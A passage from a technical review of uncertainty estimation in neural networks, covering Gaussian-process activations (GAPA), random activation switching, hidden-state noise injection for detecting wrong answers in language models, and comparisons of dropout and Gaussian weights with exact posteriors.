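Wieczorek and colleagues replace the delta method with the exact mean and variance of each activation function under a Gaussian input. They also fit a few scaling factors on held-out data, because errors build up with depth. On ImageNet, a network with Gaussian weights had an NLL of 0.89 and an ECE of 3.5% when it used only the mean weights. Propagating means and variances lowered these to 0.86 and 1.4%, and took about as long as three random passes. Averaging four random passes gave 0.89 and 1.6%. Temperature scaling reached an ECE of 1.3% with almost no extra computation, but its NLL was higher than propagation's, at 0.88.

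The exact formulas still assume that every pre-activation is Gaussian. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) points out that this assumption is exact only at the first hidden layer, even when the network inputs are Gaussian. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) uses similar Gaussian approximations to avoid repeated sampling on hardware with limited computing power.

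### Ignoring correlations between units

The 2026 version of GAPA uses a diagonal covariance, meaning that it stores one variance per unit and no covariances. Even if the random activations in one layer are independent, the next layer mixes them and creates correlations. Suppose two units in the next layer both copy an activation with variance 0.352. Their difference is always zero and their sum has variance 1.41, but the diagonal covariance gives both the difference and the sum a variance of 0.70.

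The 2025 version kept these correlations in linear layers by using the full matrix WΣWᵀ, where Σ holds the covariances of the inputs. For a layer with 3,072 units, this matrix has more than nine million entries per input. Bergna and colleagues argue from their results that the diagonal version is sufficient, but they also list GAPA-Full, which presumably uses full covariances and detects unfamiliar images better.

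### Results for images and regression

The first test used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with the other dataset as the unfamiliar one. AUROC here uses the entropy of the predictions. The Laplace approximation, GAPA's main competitor, uses the curvature of the loss to fit a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights.

| Method | ECE, MNIST | OOD AUROC, MNIST | ECE, Fashion-MNIST | OOD AUROC, Fashion-MNIST | Test time, MNIST |
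|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.005 | 0.919 | 0.007 | 0.846 | 1.2 s |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.850 | 4.3 s |
| Ensemble | 0.038 | 0.936 | 0.041 | 0.863 | 11.9 s |
| Laplace (KFAC) | 0.042 | 0.971 | 0.020 | 0.909 | 2.9 s |
| GAPA, diagonal | 0.016 | 0.963 | 0.009 | 0.941 | 2.1 s |
| GAPA-Full | 0.013 | 0.969 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 8.9 s |

GAPA clearly improves the detection of unfamiliar images with little extra computation, but it worsens calibration on familiar ones. On MNIST, negative log-likelihood (NLL) rose from 0.068 to 0.073. Another table in the same paper lists GAPA's MNIST results as an expected calibration error of 0.049 and an NLL of 0.109, which would mean that calibration worsened more.

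The paper's other experiments suggest that the variance is often too large on familiar data. In a four-layer MNIST network, NLL was 0.068 with the process only on the third layer, 0.117 with it only on the last layer, and 0.142 with processes on all four, while AUROC rose from 0.933 to 0.951 and 0.953. Increasing the number of neighbours from 1 to 500, which can only reduce the variance, lowered ECE from about 0.062 to 0.015, so the "conservative" shortcut made calibration worse.

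For CIFAR-10, Bergna and colleagues added GAPA to pretrained residual networks and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. These are the results for ResNet-44:

| Method | NLL | OOD AUROC | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.275 | 0.885 | 0.8 s |
| GAPA | 0.230 | 0.931 | 2.9 s |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 0.206 | 0.890 | 1.0 s |
| Laplace, diagonal | 0.218 | 0.860 | 0.9 s |
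| Laplace, sampled | 0.200 | 0.899 | 2,510 s |
| Laplace, variational | 0.201 | 0.928 | 273 s |

GAPA has the best AUROC, slightly better than that of a method that takes almost a hundred times as long. The slowest methods have the best NLLs, but the diagonal Laplace approximation and Gaussian weights also have better NLLs than GAPA and take about a third as long as it does. GAPA is therefore a good choice for detecting unfamiliar images quickly, but other methods give better probabilities on familiar ones.

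In regression, GAPA had the lowest NLL on all three datasets in the 2026 paper. On taxi trips it scored 3.11, against 3.78 for the plain network and 3.23 for the best Laplace variant. But for these tests, Bergna and colleagues also trained a small network on the labels to predict the noise at each input. They don't report results for the plain network with the same addition, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the Gaussian processes.

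### The language-model test

GAPA needs only one pass through the network, unlike methods that add random noise to a language model's hidden states and average over many passes. Bergna and colleagues applied it to the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B. For each chosen layer, they stored about 12 million pre-activations from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compressed them with k-means.

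For each position in a text, the method gives a mean and a variance for the logits of the 512 most likely next tokens. It then uses these means and variances to sample 512 sets of logits, which takes little compute because the network doesn't run again. The score for the text is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, averaged over all positions. The task was to use this score to tell unseen WikiText passages from passages in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

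With the process at layer 27 and roughly a thousand or more inducing points, GAPA beat the best possible temperature scaling of the logits, even though the temperature was tuned on the test data. So a single temperature can't reproduce GAPA's signal. Later layers generally worked better, with a drop in the middle of the network. A Laplace approximation on the last layer did no better than chance, but it was a weak baseline because its curvature estimate had collapsed to nearly zero.

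To keep the calculation manageable, GAPA treats the attention weights as exact and propagates variance only through the values they average. Bergna and colleagues also derived a rule that includes uncertainty in the attention weights, but found that variances could then grow quickly with depth.

The experiment tests whether GAPA can distinguish text by source, not whether it can detect the model's errors. It includes no calibration scores or questions with right and wrong answers. It also lacks the most obvious baseline, the distance from a passage's activations to the nearest stored ones. Most importantly, Bergna and colleagues say that OpenWebText is probably familiar to LLaMA. It is unfamiliar only relative to the WikiText cache, so a high score doesn't show that the text is unfamiliar to LLaMA.

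### What the posterior is conditioned on

The language-model test points to a problem with calling GAPA's variance "epistemic uncertainty". In ordinary Gaussian-process regression, each observation reveals one value of an unknown function. In GAPA, the function is ReLU or tanh, which is known everywhere. ReLU(4) is 4, but the worked example gives it a variance of 0.981. The calculation is a correct posterior for a model that treats the activation function as unknown between the stored points, but it isn't a posterior over the weights or over the relationship between inputs and labels.

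As with any Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, GAPA's variance formula doesn't include the labels, which isn't a fault in itself. But GAPA's stored points don't need labels at all. Adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the cache would lower the uncertainty near them, even though the network would have learned nothing about how to classify them. If all the training labels were wrong, the variances of the frozen network would stay the same. The variances measure how far an input's activations are from stored activations, which can be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs but doesn't directly indicate how much the network has learned from the labels.

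In the 2025 paper, GAPA-Free set the kernel from simple statistics and used labels only to rescale the final variance, while GAPA-Variational fitted the covariances and kernel to the labels. This fitting lowered the NLL on the taxi data to 3.268, compared with 3.668 for GAPA-Free and 3.763 for the plain network. The 2026 version uses fixed kernels again because they need no labels or further training.

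Even as a measure of distance, the variance depends on what the network preserves about its inputs. As with learned multipliers, an input variable that was always zero in training gets outgoing weights near zero, so GAPA assigns little extra variance even to a large change in it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) puts Gaussian processes on the features of networks that replace engineering simulations. It warns that the resulting epistemic variance may not rise under every kind of shift.

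SNGP, which has a Gaussian process as its output layer, is designed to prevent this during training. *probly* describes it as limiting how much each residual block can stretch distances, so that distances between features roughly reflect distances between inputs. GAPA can't impose such a limit on a frozen network, but its AUROC on ResNet-44 was still higher, at 0.931 against SNGP's 0.901.

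## Random activation functions and noise added to hidden states

Gaussian-process activations have a prior and a posterior, even though the function they treat as unknown is already known. Simpler designs, which have neither, randomise the activation function or add noise to the network's hidden states, and the designer picks or tunes the amount of randomness. Researchers judge these designs mainly by whether the spread of the outputs helps to predict mistakes.

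### Gaussian noise after a ReLU

An early design of this kind adds Gaussian noise to each unit's output. Shridhar, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ProbAct*, replaced ReLU with

f(x) = max(0, x) + σε

where ε is a standard normal number and σ sets the size of the noise. Because σ doesn't depend on x, the noise is equivalent to a random bias wherever a linear layer comes next. If all inputs share the draws, such a layer has a single distribution over its parameters, in which only the biases vary.

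The user can fix σ or train it along with the weights. When Shridhar and colleagues trained one σ for the whole network, it drifted towards zero. Noise makes the training data harder to fit, and the loss, unlike that of Concrete Dropout, has no entropy term to favour it. When they trained a separate σ for each unit and limited it to between 0 and 2, the values clustered near those limits.

The noise improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, where the version with limited σ reached 88.9%, compared with 87.3% for ReLU. At least some of the benefit comes from training with the noise, because a network trained with a single σ still beat an ordinary ReLU network after plain ReLU replaced its noisy function. Shridhar and colleagues describe the noisy network as an infinite ensemble and plot its predictive uncertainty, but they report no calibration score.

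Stoyanova, Ghandi and Tavakol (2023), in *Toward Robust Uncertainty Estimation with Random Activation Functions*, train the networks in an ensemble separately and give each its own random activation function, which then stays fixed. This makes the ensemble more diverse but still requires training every network.

### Switching between two functions

Sarhangzadeh and colleagues choose activation functions at random within a single network. On every forward pass, each unit applies an alternative function g with probability p, and otherwise applies the network's usual function f. They set p to 0.5 and switch randomly in both training and testing. Training minimises the ordinary task loss, with no prior and no KL term. To make a prediction, they average the class probabilities over five passes, and they use the variance of those probabilities as the uncertainty score.

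For image classification, g is SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU defined as z·sigmoid(z). For segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, g is tanh.

The noise that switching adds to one unit is easy to calculate. For a given pre-activation z, the output is

h = f(z) + m·(g(z) − f(z))

where m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Only m is random, and its variance is p(1 − p), so

variance of h = p(1 − p)·(g(z) − f(z))²

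A unit is therefore noisy only where the two functions disagree. ReLU and SiLU differ by |z|·sigmoid(−|z|), which is zero at z = 0, peaks at 0.278 when |z| is about 1.28, and then fades. ReLU and tanh differ by almost 1 for very negative z and by about z − 1 for large positive z. With p = 0.5, this gives the following variances:

| Pre-activation | ReLU or SiLU | ReLU or tanh |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0003 | 0.25 |
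| −1.28 | 0.019 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.28 | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 10 | below 0.000001 | 20 |

An unfamiliar input that produces large pre-activations throughout the network could make passes that switch between ReLU and SiLU agree almost perfectly, so the prediction would look certain. Suppose 100 units feed an output through weights of 0.5. Switching gives the output a variance of 0.48 if every pre-activation is 1.28, but only 0.007 if every pre-activation is 5. With dropout at a rate of 0.2, the variance instead rises from 10 to 156. Switching between ReLU and tanh behaves more like dropout for positive pre-activations.

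Unlike GAPA, neither pair of functions compares the input with the training data, so a pre-activation of 1.28 gets the same noise whether it was typical in training or never occurred.

These variances are for single units, and Sarhangzadeh and colleagues point out that later layers can amplify or damp them. Training may also make later layers insensitive to the switching when images are familiar, but not necessarily when they are unfamiliar. This could explain how the method detects unfamiliar images even with SiLU, but the experiments don't test it.

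One set of switches defines one function for all inputs, as with activation functions drawn from a Gaussian process, but there is no distribution over the weights to compare with a posterior. The data affect the spread only through the trained weights, as in dropout with a fixed rate.

Sarhangzadeh and colleagues don't split uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, and they call the variance a combined measure. But the variance measures only disagreement between passes, so it leaves out any aleatoric uncertainty that all the passes share.

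### How well switching works

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 and on MiniImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The unfamiliar images are house numbers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images for MiniImageNet. Test-time augmentation averages predictions over altered copies of each image.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | OOD AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MiniImageNet | ECE, MiniImageNet | OOD AUROC, MiniImageNet |
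|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.5% | 0.011 | 0.842 | 64.7% | 0.067 | 0.816 |
| Test-time augmentation | 94.2% | 0.011 | 0.936 | 68.5% | 0.044 | 0.791 |
| Ensemble of five | 94.9% | 0.009 | 0.919 | 70.5% | 0.039 | 0.841 |
| Activation switching | 94.6% | 0.009 | 0.951 | 66.9% | 0.031 | 0.864 |

The difference in ECE on CIFAR-10 is tiny, but the improvement in detecting unfamiliar images is large. The ensemble is more accurate on both datasets and has a better Brier score on CIFAR-10 (0.074 against 0.083). On microscope images of tissue, switching has about twice the ensemble's ECE (0.037 against 0.018) but again detects unfamiliar images best.

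It doesn't always detect out-of-distribution images well. A segmentation network trained on aerial photographs of Massachusetts roads barely distinguished them from another collection of road images, with an AUROC of 0.567. An ensemble scored 0.573.

The comparison with dropout is also weak. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues fixed the dropout rate at 0.2 after every activation block and used five passes, whereas Gal and Ghahramani had found that dropout's error on CIFAR-10 took about 100 passes to settle. Tuned dropout might do better.

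The number of training runs behind the results is unclear. The main text describes the segmentation and CIFAR-10 results as averages over three random seeds, but the appendix states that every method except the ensemble used a single seed. The tables give a spread only for switching, so a reader can't tell whether small differences between it and the other methods are due to chance.

In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, the NLL fell from 0.223 with one pass to 0.162 with five, then rose to 0.176 with ten. Averaging more passes from the same network can't raise the expected NLL, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average logarithm. The rise of 0.014 must therefore come from chance or from some difference between the runs, and it may indicate how large the random variation is.

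Switching saves training time but not prediction time. Five passes over the CIFAR-10 test set took 14.2 seconds with switching, compared with 13.7 seconds for dropout and 13.3 seconds for the ensemble. A single ordinary pass took 2.8 seconds.

### Hidden noise and token sampling

A language model can give varied answers without any internal noise. At each step, the network calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. Low temperature settings favour likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Noise in the hidden states, the values that pass between layers, acts before the draw and changes the probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, sorting a language model's uncertainty by whether it enters through the input, the parameters,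 the token probabilities or the decoding.

Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, a logit difference of 0.41. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 returns B in 40% of draws. At temperature zero, B is chosen only if noise in the hidden states raises its logit above A's. If the noise shifts the logit difference with a standard deviation of 1, this happens in 34% of draws. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it happens about once in 40,000. Hidden noise therefore shows how easily the model's division of probability between answers changes, whereas token sampling reflects the division itself.

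Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained language models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters that switch randomly between ReLU and SiLU. In the versions they tested most, the random choice applies only to negative pre-activations, so units with positive pre-activations have no noise. One aim was speed, because a processor can skip the many exact zeros that ReLU produces. Models trained only with ReLU perform worse, but training with random switching and finishing with a short phase of pure ReLU gave better ReLU models.

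They also left the switching on while generating text. The larger model then averaged 0.505 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 0.515 for a SiLU model and 0.486 for a ReLU model. They also used switching to generate several different answers to each question, and kept the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token. Switching did better than temperature sampling on the factual questions in Natural Questions and worse on those in TriviaQA.

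Lomeli and colleagues wanted diverse answers and didn't test whether disagreement predicts errors. Their sample answers suggest that it would be an imperfect guide:

| Question | Answers in 20 draws | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who printed the first book with movable type in Germany? | Johannes Gutenberg (20) | Johannes Gutenberg |
| Who played Michael Jackson in the Jackson 5 film? | Michael Jackson (20) | Alex Burrall, among others |
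| When did ibuprofen become available over the counter? | 1982 (11), 1988 (4), other years (5) | 1983 or 1984 |
| What is the atomic number of indium? | 5 (14), 49 (5), 84 (1) | 49 |

The answers about Gutenberg are unanimous, as are those about Michael Jackson, but only the Gutenberg answers are right. The variation between answers is more useful for the questions about ibuprofen and indium, where the most common answer is wrong.

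Lomeli and colleagues also tried making a unit output x with probability sigmoid(x) and zero otherwise, so that its average output is exactly SiLU(x). This worked poorly in early tests, possibly in part because of the output's high variance. At x = −1, the variance is 0.20, about eleven times that of an even switch between ReLU and SiLU.

### Noise injection for finding wrong answers

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, do make a Bayesian argument, though a loose one. They want to flag questions that a language model answers wrongly. For each question, their method works as follows:

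1. Draw a noise vector whose entries are uniform between 0 and α.
2. Generate an answer at temperature 0.5, adding this same vector to the activations of the feed-forward blocks in roughly the top third of the layers, at every token.
3. Repeat with new noise until there are ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the final answers and flag the question if it is high.

If seven answers are "3" and three are "4", the entropy is 0.61. The AUROC measures how well the entropy separates questions whose majority answer is wrong from the rest. The tests covered school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about common sense (CSQA), and trivia questions (TriviaQA). Each cell shows the AUROC with token sampling alone, then with noise also added to the hidden states.

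| Model | Maths | Common sense | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
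| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The noise helped in almost every case, most of all in maths, where a long chain of reasoning gives small changes more chances to affect the answer. It didn't reduce accuracy in the main maths test, where Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters got 24.1% right with noise and 23.6% without. But these models are small and old, and the choice of uncertainty score can matter more than the noise. On trivia, the same model reached 0.793 without noise when Liu and colleagues used the entropy of the token probabilities, adjusted for answer length, instead of the entropy of the final answers.

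Liu and colleagues also tested hidden noise alone by setting the temperature to zero. Llama 2's answers still had higher entropy on questions it got wrong than on those it got right. Entropy from hidden noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with entropy from token sampling alone. The researchers interpret the two as complementary, with hidden noise capturing mainly epistemic uncertainty and token sampling mainly aleatoric uncertainty. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of entropy, so even two runs of the same method wouldn't agree perfectly.

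Liu and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation treats the noise as random biases and every other parameter as known exactly. Each draw gives one complete network, which stays the same for a whole answer. But they chose the size of the noise, α, using validation questions, not the training data. For Mistral they used 0.03 on maths, 0.07 on common sense and 0.01 on trivia, whereas a posterior over one model's weights would be the same for all three tasks.

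They argue that noise on the biases has much the same effect as noise on the weights. But their derivation adds the same random number to all of a unit's incoming weights and assumes that the sum of the unit's inputs hardly changes. Independent noise on each weight would give the unit's pre-activation a variance that depends on the squares of the inputs, as in local reparameterization.

Adding the same noise vector to every chosen layer worked better than adding a separate vector to each. For Llama 3.2 on maths, the AUROC was 0.827 with shared noise and 0.802 with separate noise. Transformer layers add their outputs to a running total, so separate noise partly cancels out. Ignoring how the layers transform the noise, the total over eight layers has a standard deviation 2.8 times as large with shared noise as with separate noise. Both used the same α, so the advantage of shared noise may come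 simply from more total noise.

Dropout is less suitable for these models because many of them, including Llama, don't use it in training. When Liu and colleagues dropped 1% of the outputs of the upper feed-forward layers at test time, accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. Accuracy was 70.8% with additive noise.

They report accuracy after discarding the most uncertain answers and call this calibration, but it tests only how well the method ranks questions by uncertainty. They don't report expected calibration error (ECE), so the results don't show whether the method can produce a reliable probability that an answer is right.

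### Other reasons for disagreement

Varying a model's parameters doesn't always help to find errors. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, trained five LoRA adapters for the same model with different random seeds and measured how much their answers disagreed. On trivia, this disagreement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.50 for both Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (27 billion), no better than guessing. Token sampling from a single model reached 0.73 and 0.64 respectively. On maths, the adapters did slightly better than token sampling for Llama 3, at 0.60 against 0.53. The adapters are a restricted kind of weight noise, so these results don't contradict those for noise added to hidden states.

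Methods that do not change the hidden states are strong competitors to noise injection. Ou and colleagues compared 21 ways of measuring uncertainty on models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The best overall, Deg and EigV, compare several answers that the model generates in the ordinary way. They work through a normal text interface, whereas noise injection needs access to the model's internals.

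Noise added to hidden states may also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one sentence, and asked which sentence was affected. With enough dropout or Gaussian noise, every model chose correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. At moderate noise levels, the models could do this and still answer simple questions about the sentences almost perfectly. Some of the variation under noise injection could therefore be a reaction to the disturbance itself, although Liu never asked the models about it.

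The models' tolerance for noise varied widely. Mistral-Small-24B stayed above 95% accuracy on the simple questions up to a standard deviation of 0.004, and Seed-OSS-36B up to 0.27. A noise level that works for one model may therefore have no effect on another or ruin its answers. Liu and colleagues partly solve this by scaling the noise to the size of the activations. With one such setting for all three tasks, Llama 3.2 reached an AUROC of 0.799 on maths, about halfway between its score without noise and its score with noise tuned for that task. This setting was still chosen using questions with known answers.

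## Comparisons with exact and near-exact posteriors

Noise can help identify a network's wrong answers even if the distribution it produces is far from the Bayesian posterior. Measuring the difference requires a problem whose posterior is known exactly or almost exactly. Researchers can write down the posterior for linear models and calculate it for infinitely wide networks. For a few small image classifiers, they have sampled from it using huge amounts of computation. Nearly all of these comparisons test dropout or independent Gaussian weights.

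### One weight

Take a network that multiplies its input by a single weight w, and let every training input and every target be 1. With dropout at a rate of 0.5 and the usual rescaling, the output is 2w half the time and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error is

½(1 − 2w)² + ½(1 − 0)² = (1 − w)² + w²

This is smallest at w = 0.5. The trained network then outputs 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The number of training examples, N, doesn't appear in the calculation.

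The exact posterior narrows as the number of examples, N, grows. With prior and noise variances of 1, the posterior for the weight is Gaussian with mean N/(N + 1) and standard deviation 1/√(N + 1), which is about 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000.

Weight decay doesn't fix this. The variational derivation of dropout requires a penalty that shrinks as the number of examples, N, grows. With that penalty, the standard deviation is 0.5 × N/(N + 1). It is 0.25 after one example and rises towards 0.5, so the network becomes less certain with more data.

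The example is unfavorable to dropout because the network has only one weight, so dropping it leaves no others to make the prediction. Suppose instead that 100 units each carry a copy of the input and each weight has a prior variance of 1/100, which leaves the exact answer unchanged. Ignoring weight decay, dropout now gives a sensible mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.099. This standard deviation is almost exactly right for 100 examples, but it is only a third of the correct value for 10 examples and about ten times the correct value for 10,000. The spread is set by the layer's width and the dropout rate, so it matches the posterior's spread only by coincidence.

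Ian Osband raised this objection in 2016, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) turned it into a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If a dropout network is trained to the optimum at a fixed dropout rate, repeating every training example any number of times doesn't change the distribution of its outputs. This holds for any loss, weight penalty and architecture. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real datasets rarely consist of exact copies, but a program that explores by trying the same action repeatedly collects data of roughly this kind.

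Suppose such a program chooses between an action with an unknown reward, which has paid 1 every time, and an alternative known to pay 0.6. Under Thompson sampling with the one-weight dropout network, the program draws a value of 0 for the better action half the time, so it takes the worse action in half of all rounds, however long it runs. With the exact posterior after 100 trials, it would take the worse action about once in 20,000 rounds.

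Osband and colleagues also describe a method that passes the test. Each member of an ensemble trains on targets with fresh noise added, and a penalty pulls its weights towards its own random draw from the prior. In the one-weight case, the fitted weight is the sum of the noisy targets plus the prior draw, divided by N + 1. Its variance across members is 1/(N + 1), which equals the posterior variance. However, each sample requires training another member.

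### Letting the data set the rate

One response is to learn the dropout rate instead of fixing it. Gal analysed this case for linear regression in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis. He showed that as the amount of data grows without limit, the best rate under the variational objective goes to zero and the approximation collapses to a single point, as the exact posterior does. A learned rate therefore changes in the right direction as data are added.

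It can move much too fast, however. Solving the same objective for the one-weight network gives these standard deviations:

| Training examples | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.5 | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00000000002 |

The learned dropout rate is 44% after one example and 1% after ten, and then falls roughly as e^(−N/2), where N is the number of examples. Dropout can represent uncertainty about a weight only by sometimes setting it to zero. Once the data rule out zero, each drop causes a large error, so training makes drops extremely rare. The exact posterior allows small changes to the weight, and its width shrinks only as 1/√N.

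In large networks the error can be in the opposite direction. In the straight-line experiment by Gal and colleagues, the learned dropout rates stayed high even after 10,000 points. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation in the limit of infinite data, but note that there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how large the error is with finite data.

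When the dropout rate is tuned by hand, the best choice can depend on whether one uses the variational objective or the test log-likelihood. Gal compared the two on networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained at several dropout rates. When he assumed little observation noise (a precision of 50), the two measures rose and fell together. With a precision of 10, a rate of 0.5 gave a better objective than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. This conflict disappeared when he repeated the experiment with a thousand times as much data. One possible explanation he suggested is that the dropout rate may be part of the model, not the approximation. If so, learning the rate means choosing between models, which does not necessarily bring the approximation closer to the posterior of any one of them.

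### Ten weights and 1,024 networks

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, used a model with ten weights instead of one. The model is a weighted sum of ten bump-shaped functions spaced at regular intervals. They drew the true weights from a standard Gaussian, generated noisy observations from the resulting curve and fitted the weights in several ways. Because the model is linear in its weights and the noise level is known, the exact posterior is a Gaussian with a simple formula.

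Dropout either keeps or drops each of ten weights, so it can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks, each a point in a ten-dimensional space. None of these points matches the true weights. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution is infinite, compared with 3.19 for independent Gaussian weights.

Dropout's infinite divergence is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because any finite set of points would give the same result, including 1,024 perfect draws from the exact posterior or the HMC samples that serve as a reference elsewhere. A single trained network with no uncertainty also scores infinity, so the measure doesn't distinguish it from dropout. The finite scores aren't very informative either. Gaussians with some correlations between the weights scored from 0.84 to 4.25, and two of these more flexible versions did worse than independent Gaussians.

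The paper's argument about where the points lie is better. One trained weight vector determines all 1,024 positions, because one point is the full vector and each of the others is that vector with some entries set to zero. The exact posterior here has a single peak, but the dropout distribution has 1,024 whatever the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues fairly call this a design artefact. The curves they plot for the 1,024 networks spread out according to which bumps are missing, not where observations are scarce.

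### Uncertainty between clusters of data

For most purposes, a strange distribution over weights would be acceptable if it gave the right predictions. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) therefore examines how dropout and independent Gaussian weights can affect the variance of the output. It considers two requirements separately: the family of distributions must contain something close to the posterior, and training must then find it.

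Their first two theorems concern fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

When the weights are independent and Gaussian, and an input r lies on the straight line between inputs p and q, the output variance at r is at most the sum of the output variances at p and q in two cases. In the first, the line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q. In the second, the line crosses the plane where one input variable is zero at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q.

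If dropout applies only to the hidden units, a stronger result holds. The variance is a convex function of the input, so at any point on a line segment it is at most the larger of the variances at the two ends. If dropout also applies to the inputs, the weaker bound is that the variance at the origin can't exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surrounds it. This bound also holds for Gaussian dropout.

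Suppose the training data form two clusters, around −1 and 1, and the standard deviation of the network's output is 0.1 at both. At 0, the standard deviation can then be at most 0.1 with dropout and 0.14 with independent Gaussians over the weights. These limits hold for any optimiser, prior or dropout rate.

The reason is easiest to see for dropout. With the first layer fixed, the output is a sum of hidden activations hᵢ(x) times random output weights wᵢ, plus a bias b. Because the weights are independent,

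variance at x = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ)·hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

A ReLU activation is zero on one side of a boundary and grows linearly on the other, so its square is convex. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex, so it can't have a hump in the middle.

Correlated weights can produce the hump. Take three hidden units, ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), with output weights ξ, −2ξ and ξ, where ξ is one standard normal number. The random function is then a triangle of height ξ over the gap and zero outside it. Drawing the three weights independently, with the same variances of 1, 4 and 1, destroys the cancellation:

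| Input | Variance, correlated weights | Variance, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |

Exact Bayesian linear regression has a convex variance, so convexity alone is not an error. Foong and colleagues therefore also had to show that the exact posterior of a neural network behaves differently. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in two dimensions and used HMC and a Gaussian process as references. They included the Gaussian process because, with suitably scaled priors, a network's posterior converges to that of a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, and the Gaussian process posterior can be calculated exactly.

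The two reference posteriors were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain in the gap between the data clusters than near the data. Dropout and the approximation with independent Gaussian weights were as confident in the gap as at the clusters. The model and prior were the same throughout, so the approximations caused the overconfidence.

### Deeper networks

The restriction disappears in principle with two hidden layers. The third theorem in the same paper shows that a wide enough ReLU network of this depth can match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function at once, as closely as desired, over any closed, bounded region of inputs. This holds for both independent Gaussian weights and dropout at any fixed rate.

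For Gaussian weights, the construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. The earlier weights have almost no noise, so both units are nearly deterministic functions of the input. One computes the desired mean and the other the square root of the desired variance. The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds the required variance. The theorem fails if dropout also applies to the inputs, however deep the network is. It also covers only the mean and variance at each input, not how predictions at different inputs vary together.

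Results conflict on whether training finds such a solution. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) stresses that the one-layer theorem has important conditions. It also compares two networks with independent Gaussian weights, trained on the same kind of synthetic data. Uncertainty increases only a little between the clusters in the network with one hidden layer, and clearly more in the one with three layers.

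Foong and colleagues measured the size of the uncertainty as well as its shape. At 300 points along a line through both clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the infinitely wide reference by that of the approximation. A perfect match would give 1 everywhere. Dropout and Gaussian weights were often overconfident by a factor of about ten in the gap and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Adding layers didn't help. A deep network's uncertainty can therefore rise visibly in the gap and still be far too small there.

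They also started training from a solution that already had the right mean and variance. Optimising the variational objective from that point removed the uncertainty in the gap again. Poor optimisation therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the worse solution scored better on the objective. A likely reason is that the KL divergence compares distributions over weights, and a small divergence doesn't require a good match between the functions the weights produce.

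### What the missing uncertainty costs

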